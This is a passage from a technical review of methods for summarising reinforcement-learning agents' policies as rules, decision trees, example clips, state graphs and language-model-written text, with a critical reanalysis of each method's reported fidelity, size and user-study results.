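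The rule learner handles only two classes, so they fitted it twice, first to separate turning from moving forward, then to separate right turns from left turns. The table shows all the rules, with the share of matching states in which the agent acted as the rule predicts.

| Predicted action | Condition | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | wall ahead | 58% |
| Right, if turning | wall to the left | 88% |
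| Right, if turning | goal to the right | 100% |
| Right, if turning | lava ahead and lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| Right, if turning | lava ahead, empty cell ahead to the right, empty cell to the left | 69% |

These six rules have nine literals, so their total complexity is 15. The first stage was right in 80% of states and the second in 84%. McCarthy and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent follows consistent rules and that the method found them.

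The F1-score for turning, only 62%, makes that conclusion doubtful. This score combines the share of predicted turns that were correct with the share of actual turns that the rules predicted, and gives no credit for correctly predicting a forward move. Write t for the share of all states in which the rules correctly predict a turn. The rules are wrong in 20% of states, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + 0.20} = 0.62 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 0.163$$

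The rules therefore made more mistakes than correct predictions of a turn.

The agreement rates also limit how many of those mistakes were false alarms. Even if every predicted turn came from the wall rule, which has the lower agreement, false alarms would make up only about 12% of all states. At least 8% must then be missed turns. It follows that the agent turned in roughly 24% to 36% of states and that the rules missed between a third and just over half of those turns. The one-line summary "the agent always moves forward" would have been right 64% to 76% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is a modest improvement. (These estimates assume that all the published figures describe the same states.)

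The rules correctly predicted a forward move in 63.7% of states. The first stage also correctly identified a turn in 16.3% of states. If the second stage's average accuracy of 84% holds for those turns, the rules predicted the correct turn in another 16.3% × 0.84 = 13.7% of states. The two stages together therefore have a fidelity of about 77%.

Someone who saw the six rules without any of these numbers would probably believe several things that aren't true:

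- *The agent turns when it faces a wall.* In 42% of those states it tried to walk into the wall.
- *The agent never steps into lava.* It did so in about 1% of the states with lava ahead, and each time the episode ended in failure.
- *The agent goes straight on unless lava or a wall is in the way.* At least a third of its turns happened in other states.
- *The agent turns right when the goal is to its right.* That rule applies only if the first stage has already predicted a turn. If the goal is to the right and the cell ahead is empty, the full summary predicts a forward move, which would take the agent past the goal.

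A few stuck episodes may explain why an agent with a 97% success rate walks into walls so often. An agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is, receives the same image and is likely to repeat the move until time runs out. If the time limit were 100 moves, 20 such episodes would add about 2,000 states with a wall ahead to the log, possibly more than all the successful episodes together. Counting each distinct state once per episode would show whether this happened.

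The log also mixes data from three networks. Two of them might nearly always turn at a wall while the third often gets stuck there, in which case "58%" describes none of them. A reviewer usually has to approve one particular network, so each should have its own log and rules.

The last rule in the table probably has a different problem. With lava ahead and an empty cell on the left, the best turn may depend on where the goal is, and the goal may lie outside the six cells. If so, the rules can't distinguish the states, and no additional rule can raise the 69%.

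In this summary, states that match no rule count as forward moves in the first stage and as left turns in the second, although no printed rule mentions either action. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* also turns explanations into rules. Some states match none of its rules, either because the method removed rare conditions or because those states never appeared in the log, and a separate approximation chooses their action. Readers should at least be able to see when they are relying on a default like this. *AutoDOViz* helps by displaying each rule with a chart of how much of the data it covers.

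### Debugging, constraints and feedback

McCarthy and colleagues suggest using the rules to debug the agent, constrain it and gather feedback from people, but did not test any of these uses.

The agreement rates, more than the rules themselves, make debugging look promising. "Turn at a wall" is unremarkable on its own, but its 58% agreement rate gives a developer reason to pull up the states where the agent didn't follow the rule and look for a pattern.

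The lava rule could be used as a constraint that blocks the forward move whenever lava is ahead, leaving the agent to choose between its two turns. This would have prevented every death in the log. A developer could add the constraint after training, which McCarthy and colleagues consider easier but arguably less safe, or during training, which they consider more work for the people involved. A person first has to judge whether the rule is a good one, because extraction only shows what the agent usually does, and a constraint based on a bad habit would make that habit permanent.

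*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* tested a version of this idea in six *Pac-Man* mazes and five simulated driving tasks. Its method, LEGIBLE, uses RIPPER to find rules about which actions an agent takes or avoids, and discards any that are less than 90% accurate or apply in less than 1% of cases. Only two of the six lava rules would meet the 90% accuracy threshold. LEGIBLE then uses symmetry to extend the remaining rules. For example, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way" also becomes a rule for east, south and west. While the agent runs, LEGIBLE blocks any action that a rule forbids. If exactly one of the rules that recommend actions applies, the agent must take the action it recommends.

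Enforcing the extended rules raised average reward in all 11 environments. In the original-sized *Pac-Man* maze it went from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while training the network for twice as long gave 1,552.4. At a simulated road intersection it rose only from 11.5 to 12.7. But when the researchers tried the extended rules one family at a time, only 5% to 16% of the families improved the reward significantly, so extracted rules have to be tested before they are enforced. In three of the driving tasks, randomly generated rules helped more often than the extended ones, so some of the improvement there may reflect weak original policies. The study enforced only the extended rules, so the gains depend partly on what people already knew about the tasks' symmetries.

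Gathering feedback on rules could save a lot of work, since one comment on "turn at a wall" covers hundreds of states. But the people giving feedback must understand the rules, and no readers took part in the lava-grid study. *AutoDOViz* describes a tool that includes Boolean rules learned from an agent's actions. Thirteen data scientists tried the tool, but they were asked to set up problems, launch jobs and interpret charts of the agent's movements, not to read the rules. The paper's claim that such rules help users understand an agent quickly therefore remains untested.

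McCarthy and colleagues also report only one rule set for the lava-grid experiment, with six rules, nine literals and about 77% fidelity, which gives a single point on the curve C(f). They mention no grids held back for testing the rules, so fidelity on new grids may be lower. Anyone with the trained networks could trace the rest of the curve with little extra work by fitting rules to one network at a time with a range of penalties and measuring their fidelity on grids left out of the fitting.

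## Decision trees, oblique rules and pruning

The Boolean rules for the lava grid had a fidelity of about 77%, and adding more rules is an inefficient way to raise it. Separate rules repeat the tests they have in common, and where the agent weighs features against one another, they need many single-feature thresholds to approximate a sloped boundary. Decision trees avoid the repetition, oblique rules test a weighted combination of features directly, and pruning shortens the result. To choose between them, a reader needs to know how much fidelity each form gains for the extra reading. Most published comparisons focus on return, so they provide only indirect evidence about this.

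### Giving more weight to costly states

Much of the later work on copying networks into trees starts from VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. VIPER uses the DAgger loop but gives some states more weight than others when it fits the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the weight as the average value of the actions minus the value of the worst one:

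$$w(s) = \mathbb{E}_a\left[Q_\pi(s,a)\right] - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here Q_π(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a in state s and the network chooses every later action. If the average covers only the network's own choices, and the network always takes its preferred action, the weight is the most return the agent can lose through one wrong action.

Suppose the lava agent will reach the goal on its sixth move, which is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. On open floor, a wrong turn adds two moves because the agent has to turn back, so the return drops to 0.48 and the weight is the difference, 0.11. With lava ahead, the worst action ends the run with a penalty of 1, so the weight is 1.59, about 14 times as much. A tree with few leaves will therefore tend to avoid the lava before it eliminates wrong turns on open floor.

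The weight depends on the worst action available, even if the tree would never take it. With lava ahead, turning left instead of right may do no harm, but that mistake gets the same weight as driving into the lava. The advantage-gap certificate measures the harm each disagreement actually does, but it can be computed only after the tree is built.

The weights may make little difference in practice. Kohler and colleagues fitted trees with and without them on simple control tasks, and both kinds scored about equally well, even on the loss that VIPER tries to minimise. On the Atari game *Pong*, trees of the same size also played about equally well with and without the weights, although the original VIPER experiments had produced smaller trees on a different version of the game. In Garrido-Merchán's experiments, ordinary trees scored slightly higher than VIPER trees, by 2.3 points on CartPole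 and 1.0 on Acrobot. The weights are a sensible precaution where rare mistakes are disastrous, but they don't reliably produce smaller trees.

### Letting a rule match any good action

VIPER gives harmless disagreements less weight. A rule learner can also stop counting them as mistakes, as *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* does by modifying an older algorithm called CN2. Like Garrido-Merchán's algorithm, CN2 builds its list one rule at a time. The modified version scores each candidate rule as

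$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

E is the number of recorded states and P is the number in which the rule's action is acceptable. Ê and P̂ are the same counts for the states that the rule matches. A rule therefore scores high only if it matches many states and its action is acceptable more often in those states than across all recorded states.

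Suppose lava is ahead in 20 of 100 recorded states. Either turn is fine in 14 of these, and the network happens to turn right in seven of them. Only a right turn works in another four, and only a left turn works in the remaining two. The rule "if lava is ahead, turn right" therefore agrees with the network in only 11 of the 20 states. An ordinary rule learner may then add literals to separate the right turns from the left turns, even though nothing useful separates them.

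The modified learner counts 18 of the 20 as correct. If a right turn is acceptable in 30 of the 100 states, the rule scores 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.12. It would score 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.23) = 0.064 under the ordinary count, with 23 right turns in the log.

The method uses the network's action probabilities to identify equally good actions. It trains the network with BDPI, an algorithm that gives nearly equal probabilities to actions of similar quality. Networks trained in other ways may strongly favor one of two equally good actions, in which case their probabilities don't show the tie.

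Each rule still gives only one action, which is fine if the rules will control the agent. If they are meant to describe a fixed network, they should list both actions. Otherwise, readers will expect a right turn in the nine states where the network turned left.

### How ORCAID builds oblique rules

Rules that name an action don't suit an agent whose action is a number, such as the torque on a joint. *ORCAID* gives each rule a formula for the action and lets the conditions test weighted sums of features. It builds the rules in five steps:

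1. **Sample states.** The algorithm runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that places the agent visits constantly don't dominate. It picks clusters at random, adds noise to their centres and looks up the network's action at each new point.
2. **Split the states.** It draws planes through randomly chosen points and fits a linear formula for the action on each side. It keeps the plane with the lowest average squared error and, if that error is still too high, adjusts the plane with an evolutionary search. It then splits each side again, until the error is low enough, too few points remain or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
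3. **Drop features.** It removes a feature from a leaf's formula if the feature's weight is tiny or the error barely rises without it.
4. **Merge regions.** If one formula fits two neighbouring regions well enough, it merges them into a single rule and simplifies the rule's conditions.
5. **Correct the rules.** It runs a DAgger loop, adding states in which the rules and the network differ widely, until the return stops improving.

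In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One model for this task has two rules. If any of three conditions holds, the car's acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, and otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is its position and v its velocity. *ORCAID* gives this model a size of 16, counting five weights in the conditions, six mentions of conditions in the rules and five numbers in the formulas. The count leaves out the thresholds in the conditions, which a reader also needs.

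The researchers also tried removing or simplifying steps of the method. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, rules from a tree of depth three earned 92% of the network's return. This fell to 68% with five clusters instead of 15, and to 78% with a constant action in place of each formula. Without merging, the rules earned 90%, but their size rose from 59 to 69. Merging therefore mainly made the summary smaller, while most of its accuracy came from the sampling and the formulas.

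### What the shorter rules give up

The researchers compared *ORCAID* with three other learners on nine control tasks. The plain tree tests one feature at a time and gives a constant action in each leaf. Cubist also tests one feature at a time but gives each rule a linear formula. RuleFit combines rules and features in one large weighted sum. The table gives each model's return as a share of the network's, followed by its size, averaged over nine runs. The last two columns give the mean squared error against the network's actions, in thousandths. Errors are comparable only within a row.

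| Task | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist | RuleFit | ORCAID's error | Cubist's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 24 | 99%, 185 | 97%, 49 | 82%, 61 | 17 | 22 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 93%, 1,625 | 95%, 250 | 60%, 43 | 24 | 21 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 316 | 39%, 4,099 | 88%, 1,161 | 79%, 137 | 71 | 64 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 19 | 85%, 848 | 82%, 27 | 78%, 61 | 15 | 8 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 146 | 5%, 4,147 | 69%, 1,595 | 7%, 94 | 12 | 12 |
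| Reacher | 80%, 457 | 56%, 3,328 | 81%, 4,820 | 42%, 212 | 3 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 95%, 2,384 | 101%, 2,761 | 87%, 109 | 59 | 36 |
| Hopper | 89%, 720 | 17%, 4,238 | 86%, 850 | 85%, 287 | 51 | 46 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 47%, 6,032 | 85%, 7,500 | 46%, 721 | 51 | 42 |

According to the paper's introduction, ORCAID represents the original policy more accurately than the baselines. ORCAID was more accurate than plain trees on seven of the nine tasks, but Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID on seven tasks and tied with it on another. ORCAID's advantage over Cubist is that it was smaller on all nine tasks.

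The table also exaggerates some differences in size because it shows only one version of each model. On Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that wriggles forward, Cubist has a size of 2,761 and ORCAID 62. But at similar sizes, the two performed about equally. A version of Cubist with about 200 numbers reached 95% of the network's return with an error of 49, and a version of ORCAID with 244 numbers reached 93% with an error of 47.

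On Inverted Pendulum, Cubist did best with a single rule, a formula with four numbers. That rule earned 101% of the network's return, although its error of 17 was twice that of the larger Cubist version in the table. ORCAID still has a clear lead over Cubist at similar sizes on some tasks. On Pendulum, ORCAID earned 92% with 59 numbers, while Cubist earned 78% with 74. On Lunar Lander, ORCAID earned 90% with 316 numbers, while Cubist earned 63% with 429.

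The sizes of the plain trees also need adjusting, because each test is counted once for every leaf below it. The Mountain Car tree's size of 185 corresponds to about 27 leaves. Drawn as a tree, it has about 26 tests and 27 actions, or about 53 items in total. That is about twice ORCAID's 24, rather than nearly eight times.

These methods still don't produce a policy for Half Cheetah that people can check. The task has 17 features and six actions, and even ORCAID needed more than 3,000 numbers to reach 78% of the return.

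### Whether people can read a weighted sum

One of ORCAID's models for Pendulum has four rules, and finding a single action takes some arithmetic. Suppose the features are x = 0.8, y = 0.1 and an angular velocity v of 0.8, all on a scale from 0 to 1. One condition, −0.24y − 0.97v ≤ −0.60, holds because its left side is −0.80. Another, −0.19x − 0.41y − 0.89v ≤ −0.87, holds because its left side is −0.905. The torque is therefore −4.94x − 4.66y + 6.07, which comes to 1.65.

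That took seven multiplications. A plain tree with about the same return is seven levels deep, so a reader can find its action with at most seven comparisons and no multiplication. The tree is probably easier to use for a single state. But it takes up more than 200 lines, so someone who wants to know how the agent behaves in general will learn more from the four rules.

In *ORCAID*, six language models, rather than people, rated the summaries by answering 15 questions about each on a scale from 1 to 5. On Pendulum, they gave ORCAID an average of 4.0 and the plain tree 1.7. ORCAID scored higher than the trees on seven of the nine tasks. The trees scored higher on Hopper and Half Cheetah, where ORCAID's models were largest.

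Several of the questions ask whether a model has too many regions or parameters, so the scores partly measure size again. The judges also didn't have to work out any actions. A language model's opinion that a formula is clear is weak evidence that an inspector could use it, especially since people's own ratings have proved unreliable. In the highway study by Tambwekar and colleagues, readers preferred a format that helped them less.

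Putting a weighted sum into words takes judgement as well. One of ORCAID's conditions for Swimmer combines five features. The researchers looked at the largest positive and negative weights and suggested that the condition describes a folded body with little upward speed, possibly during the power stroke. That description is much easier to remember than the formula, but it leaves out three of the five features and would need to be checked separately.

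### Comparing two features at a time

A weighted sum is easier to read if it stands for something familiar. Kohler and colleagues' INTERPRETER method produces trees that can test either one feature or the difference between two. For example, in a game, the ball's height minus the paddle's height is a distance visible on the screen.

The number of differences grows quickly with the number of features. *Seaquest* has 172 features, which give 14,706 possible pairs. INTERPRETER therefore first removes features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. It then fits a tree with a limited number of leaves and converts the tree into a short Python program.

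Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original network on six of eight Atari games. On these games, testing differences was critical to matching the network. Some tasks were still too hard, including *Tennis* and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot.

Differences can also make a simple policy harder to read. The researchers copied a human expert's rule for growing maize, which applies fixed amounts of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program matched the rule in every state, but it used tests such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. Subtracting days from an amount of nitrogen has no obvious meaning. Three lines about dates would have been as faithful and clearer, so differences are worth allowing only between features with the same unit.

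In a user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated policies for *Pong* from INTERPRETER and three other methods, and they rated INTERPRETER highest for interpretability and trust. None of the other methods was a plain tree, so the study doesn't show whether the differences helped readers.

People can correct a program they can read. In *Seaquest*, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent for killing enemies and not for each diver it collects. The copied program rarely brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line that made the submarine go up once it had picked up a diver, and the share of runs with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

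In *Pong*, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, which is 99.9% correlated with the ball's height. The program played badly when the researchers changed the game so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height solved the problem without retraining.

These edits change only the program. When two features are correlated, the program may also rely on a different one than the network does, as in Rudin's reoffending example, so a reviewer has to run the network itself in the changed game to find out which feature it uses.

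### Cutting branches and checking the return

Ringer and Tokic shorten a finished tree by trial and error:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the shorter tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the cut if the return is above a set minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, count the visits again and repeat until every further cut fails.

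The minimum return after each cut depends on how much the return may fall in each round and overall. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, each round may lose 10 points, and the return must never fall below 160. The first cut must leave at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next cut must leave at least 182. If a cut raises the return to 230, the minimum stays at 190, so one lucky result doesn't block all later cuts.

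On CartPole, this method cut a tree from eight leaves to six while keeping its performance. Garrido-Merchán's rule lists needed about 34 rules to come close to solving the same task, although they copied different networks.

The results for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task with adjustable thrust, are harder to interpret. The table shows some of the intermediate trees.

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
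|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the one with 126, and removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. These differences may be partly real, since pruning can remove a harmful branch or a vital one. But the spread is very wide, and if it is the standard deviation across landings and each average comes from 100 landings, the difference between 31 and 32 leaves is only about twice its standard error. Anyone who picks the best of many trees will probably pick a lucky one, so the 32-leaf tree should be tested again on new landings. The spread of 149.8 also suggests a mixture of good landings and crashes, and a safety reviewer would want to know how many crashes there were.

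If a tree performs worse than the network before pruning, pruning can't close the gap. On Half Cheetah, an unpruned tree with up to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023, 44% below the network's 8,898. On Walker2d, the tree scored 1,815, 54% below the network's 3,917.

The Half Cheetah result conflicts with that of Kohler and colleagues, whose programs matched their network on this task. Ringer and Tokic used the same general method, but they describe fitting an ordinary tree and don't mention differences between features. This may partly explain the conflict.

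### Why rare branches are hard to judge

The return check is meant to protect rarely used branches that handle emergencies, but it can fail. Suppose a branch prevents a crash that would otherwise happen once in 200 landings. A check of 100 landings has a 61% chance of including no such case. If one occurs and lowers that landing's return by 300 points, the average return falls by only 3 points, well within an allowance of 10.

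Other common ways of pruning have the same weakness. Ringer and Tokic also tried replacing a branch with a single leaf when one action is dominant enough, as measured by the impurity

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of the branch's states with action k. If the agent drives on in 95% of these states and brakes in the other 5%, the impurity is only 0.095. With a limit of 0.1, the branch becomes "drive on" and the braking disappears. Checking the return worked better than this on most of their tasks.

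A safer approach is to list the hazards before pruning and start some test runs just before each one. If 50 runs begin in states where the agent ought to brake, the effect of a cut that removes braking will be obvious. Ringer and Tokic's method also records every accepted cut and its effect on the return, so a reviewer can check what it removed.

If the tree only describes a network, the right check after pruning is whether the shorter tree still matches the network in the states that the removed branch covered, not the tree's return.

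### Searching for the best small tree

A small tree that copies a complicated network may use its few leaves on decisions that hardly affect the return. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching for a tree with a high return, without training a network first.

SPOT starts with a random tree and calculates V_old(s), the return from each state. It then looks for a tree T of limited size that maximises

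$$\sum_s \Phi(s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, T(s)) \left[ R(s, T(s), s') + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s') \right]$$

T(s) is the action the tree gives in state s, P is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and R is the reward for that move. Φ(s) is the weight given to state s. The new tree therefore gives the best next actions possible for such a tree, assuming the old values apply afterwards. SPOT then recalculates the values for the new tree, repeats the process and keeps the best tree it finds.

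It finds each new tree with *branch and bound*. It divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on the score of any tree in each group. If that limit is below the score of a tree it has already found, it discards the whole group.

The method requires every state, reward and transition probability as input. The nine test problems had between 256 and 7,958 states, the trees had at most eight leaves, and each run took up to an hour. INTERPRETER copies a network in a few minutes, but someone has to train the network first. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a different search to handle a model with 1.5 million states, so small trees are not generally limited to problems with a few thousand states.

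SPOT wasn't guaranteed to find the best tree in an hour of computing either. It is certain to reach an optimal policy only if a tree of the chosen size can represent one and each search runs to completion, but in the experiments each search stopped after five minutes. SPOT beat an older direct method, OMDT, on five of the nine problems and did worse on the other four. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes helped greatly on some problems. On the firewire problem, it raised the normalised return from −0.010 to 0.638. But it lowered the return from 0.841 to 0.653 on a problem in which a tiger chases an antelope around a five-by-five grid.

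The tiger's tree has only eight leaves but is still easy to misread. Xiong and colleagues write that the tiger moves up when it is below its prey, but the test they give checks only whether the tiger's own height is at most 0.4. A tiger one row above an antelope on the bottom row would pass that test and move up, away from the antelope, so a reader who relied on the description would predict the wrong move.

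SPOT's search doesn't involve an existing network, so its trees can't describe one. But exact searches also exist for trees that classify a fixed set of examples. Someone with a modest log of a network's actions could use such a search to find the tree with the highest fidelity for each number of leaves. The results would give the tree version of C(f) for that log and show whether a poor summary is due to the learning algorithm or the size limit.

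### Which form to use

The recommendations for readers in this table are partly judgement, since few of the studies tested people.

| Form | Policy it suits | Reader it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean rule set | A few yes-or-no conditions decide the action | Someone who wants to check one behaviour at a time | Readers may overlook the default action |
| Plain decision tree | Single features with clear thresholds decide the action | Someone tracing particular states | The tree becomes very large when features trade off |
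| Set-valued rules | Several actions are often equally good | Someone who cares about outcomes more than exact moves | A rule may name an action the network doesn't take |
| Tree with feature differences | Distances between objects matter | Someone who can read and edit simple code | Differences between unlike units mean little |
| Oblique rules with formulas | Actions are numbers and there are few features | An engineer who is comfortable with equations | Nobody has tested ORCAID's rules on people |
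| Tree pruned by return | The tree will control the agent and test runs are cheap | Someone who wants a record of every cut | Rare emergencies may disappear |
| Directly optimised small tree | The task is small and fully known, and no network needs describing | Someone who must approve a controller with a handful of rules | The search may stop before finding the best tree |

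## Summaries made of examples, graphs or text

Sometimes no rule set or tree short enough to read copies the network well enough to be useful. A reviewer can then use clips of the agent acting, a graph of how it moves through a task, a written description, or answers to specific questions. These are often easier to understand than a long rule set, but many don't show what the agent will do in a given state.

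Summaries made of examples, graphs or text are harder to check than rules. A reviewer can test a rule by finding the states it covers and counting how often the agent obeys it. In the invented log of 100 lava-grid states, the agent faces lava in 20. It turns left in the six states with a wall to its right and turns right in the other 14. The table shows how each form of summary might present this behavior, and what a reader could predict from it for a state with lava ahead and a wall to the right.

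| Form | What it might contain | What a reader can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If lava is ahead and there is a wall to the right, turn left | Left |
| Clips | Two scenes in which the agent turns left at lava | Left, if the reader guesses that the wall matters |
| Graph | A group called "lava ahead", with right turns in 70% of states and left turns in 30% | A turn, more likely to the right |
| Text | The agent reliably avoids lava | Any move except forward |
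| Answer to a question | With lava ahead and a wall to the right, the agent turned left in six of six states | Left, if the reader thinks to ask |

### Clips of important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It runs the agent and scores each state by the difference between the best and worst action:

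$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Like VIPER's weights, these scores are highest near lava, so clips of the lava agent would mostly show it there.

The user sets the number of clips and their length. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one there only if it scores higher. The algorithm keeps a few moves before and after each state for context. Since the top-scoring states may all show nearly the same scene, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps whichever scores higher. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from baseline summaries, and better still from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

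The clips leave out ordinary behaviour. In *I Don't Think So* (2022), Amitai and Amir point out that two good agents may act alike in the most important states and differently almost everywhere else, so their clips look the same. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs two agents side by side, with one leading. Whenever the other would choose a different action, the algorithm lets it act on its own for a few moves, then returns it to the leader's path. The summary shows the pairs of paths whose end points differ most in value. People identified the better of two agents more successfully with these clips than with HIGHLIGHTS. A reviewer could use the same method to see where a rule set acts differently from its network, although someone would first have to estimate values for the rules.

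A worse problem with HIGHLIGHTS for safety reviews is that it scores states using the agent's own value estimates. If the network doesn't recognise lava in an unusual position, it may rate moving forward about as highly as turning. The state then gets a low score, and the reviewer never sees the clip. Trying each action in a simulator and recording the outcome would give better scores, but would require many more runs.

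### How viewers generalise from clips

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, chose examples by modelling how viewers would generalise from them:

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

T is a set of k states with the agent's actions, and the budget k controls the summary's length. M is a model of how the reader reasons. π̂(T, M) is the policy such a reader would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar it is to the real policy π.

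They modelled two kinds of reader. One imitates, expecting the agent to do what it did in similar-looking states. The other infers which outcomes earn the agent rewards and then works out how to reach them. In simulations, each kind of reader usually predicted the agent's actions poorly from examples chosen for the other. On a grid of coloured cells, the simulated goal-inferring reader predicted the agent's action in all nine test states from examples chosen for it, but in at most two from examples chosen for an imitator.

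The results with 147 people were less clear. Some participants predicted which drugs an agent would give a simulated HIV patient, with the disease and drugs disguised. Of these, 78% described imitating the examples. Participants were right 45% of the time with examples chosen for imitators and 33% of the time with the other set, while random guessing would give 25%. On the coloured grid, accuracy was about the same with either set (38% and 37%), but people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitating.

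Matching examples to readers therefore helped in one of the two tasks. The layout may explain part of the gap in that task, because the examples for imitators were separate states and the others were short sequences.

Even the better-served group got more than half of its predictions wrong, which is more worrying for a reviewer. Some participants on the coloured grid thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only colour mattered. When a prediction from a clip fails, it's hard to tell whether the clip was unrepresentative or the viewer misread it. Asking viewers to write down the rule they inferred, then testing that rule on the log, would at least help distinguish these two causes.

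### Graphs of grouped states

A rule gives the agent's next action, while a graph can show where that action tends to lead. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) proposed graphs in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow shows how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) made such graphs easier to read. It groups the states with a decision tree and describes each group in words, using predicates that the user supplies. The user also sets the size of the graph, trading accuracy for fewer nodes.

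People interpreted agents correctly 80% of the time with CAPS graphs and 10% of the time with the next best alternative. That alternative is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show how a graph would compare with a short rule list.

Grouping hides differences between states, as with the left and right turns in the "lava ahead" group. Splitting that group by whether there is a wall to the right would fix the problem but add a node.

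Grouping can also suggest routes that the agent never takes. Suppose an agent passes through a corridor twice, first on its way from the start to the key and later on its way from the key to the door. If the graph has one node for the corridor, it will show half of the moves out of that node leading to the key and half to the door. A reader following the arrows could wrongly conclude that the agent sometimes goes from the start through the corridor straight to the door.

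A graph still supports predictions that a reader can check, including some that would be hard to get from rules. For example, checking the prediction "After picking up the key, the agent goes to the door next in 95% of runs" requires only a count. The reader should check whole routes as well as single arrows.

### Several agents working together

When several agents each have their own graph, readers have to work out who cooperates with whom. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines the agents' task histories in one diagram. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble, robot 2 puts out a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together. The diagram has arrows from the rubble and the fire to the rescue, but none between the rubble and the fire, because either could have come first. Users can make the diagram smaller by leaving out agents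 or tasks that don't interest them.

For nine robots with seven search-and-rescue tasks, these diagrams averaged eight nodes, compared with 534 in a set of graphs adapted from CAPS. The comparison is uneven because each diagram covers one run, while the set of graphs covered all 100. Those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, or about 800 nodes in total. Showing the three most frequent plans, as Boggess and colleagues did in a user study, would cover 3% of these runs.

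The diagrams helped people answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. Twenty participants got an average of 4.25 out of six questions right with the diagrams, against 3.1 with the adapted graphs. Their ratings improved significantly on only one of seven measures. A reader can check the diagram's predictions about task order by looking for a run that breaks them, but a run that agrees with them is no evidence about the next run.

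### Having a language model write the summary

Written descriptions need no diagram-reading skills. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model to write them from logs, and Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to longer tasks. It works in five steps:

1. **Log the behaviour.** The researchers ran each agent for 50 episodes on small grid tasks, or five in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.
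2. **Turn it into words.** A hand-written program described what the agent could see at each step, such as a key to its left, and the action it took.
3. **Ask for a summary.** GPT-4 Turbo received these descriptions, the rewards and an explanation of the task. The instructions asked for recurring patterns, responses to obstacles and performance figures.
4. **Split long logs.** If a log was too long for the language model, it summarised the parts separately and then summarised those summaries.
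5. **Choose one version.** The model wrote several candidates (ten in the 2025 study). Software converted each into numbers representing its meaning and ranked them by distance from the average. The researchers took the one in the middle of the ranking, because those nearest the average tended to be too general and those farthest away too specific.

The only control over length was a request to be concise. The summary can't reliably cover anything that the descriptions in step 2 omit, and a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes probably won't be in the log.

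To measure accuracy, the researchers asked experts, graduate students with experience of training agents, to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims. *Recall* was the share of an expert's claims that the model's summary also contained, and *precision* was the share of the model's claims that the experts supported. A partial match counted as half. Averaged over eight agents, recall was 0.840 and precision was 0.839.

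The precision score is probably too high. When an expert's summary didn't include one of the model's claims, the researchers showed the expert the claim and asked whether it was right. It is easier to agree with a plausible sentence than to notice the behaviour unprompted. The experts had also seen only two minutes of video, too little to verify a statement about 50 episodes. Even if the score is accurate, a precision of 0.839 could mean that about one claim in six had no support, or that about one in three had only partial support.

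### Fluent claims without support

A published summary of an agent trained to unlock a door contains at least three doubtful statements:

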